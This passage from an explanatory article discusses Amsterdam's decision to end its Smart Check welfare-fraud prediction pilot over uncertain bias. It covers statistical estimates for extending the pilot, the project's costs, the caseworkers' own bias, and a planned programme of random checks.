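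The city's stated reason was that it could not rule out bias "with certainty", even though it considered the model more effective than the manual process. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the real questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the harmful kinds. The objection is sound, but the city had not shown that the bias was small.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. If the pilot lasted five months, another year at the same pace would have added roughly 3,800 applications. Under the earlier assumptions, this would have narrowed the interval for the gap between women and men from ±3.3 points to ±1.8, enough to distinguish a gap of 2.6 points from zero. It would also have wrongly flagged almost 500 more people.

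The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this decision also had consequences for fairness.

A 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to measure how much bias affects enforcement by staff. The city would check some cases at random, alongside investigations prompted by suspicion. These checks would include people whom neither caseworkers nor Smart Check would have selected.
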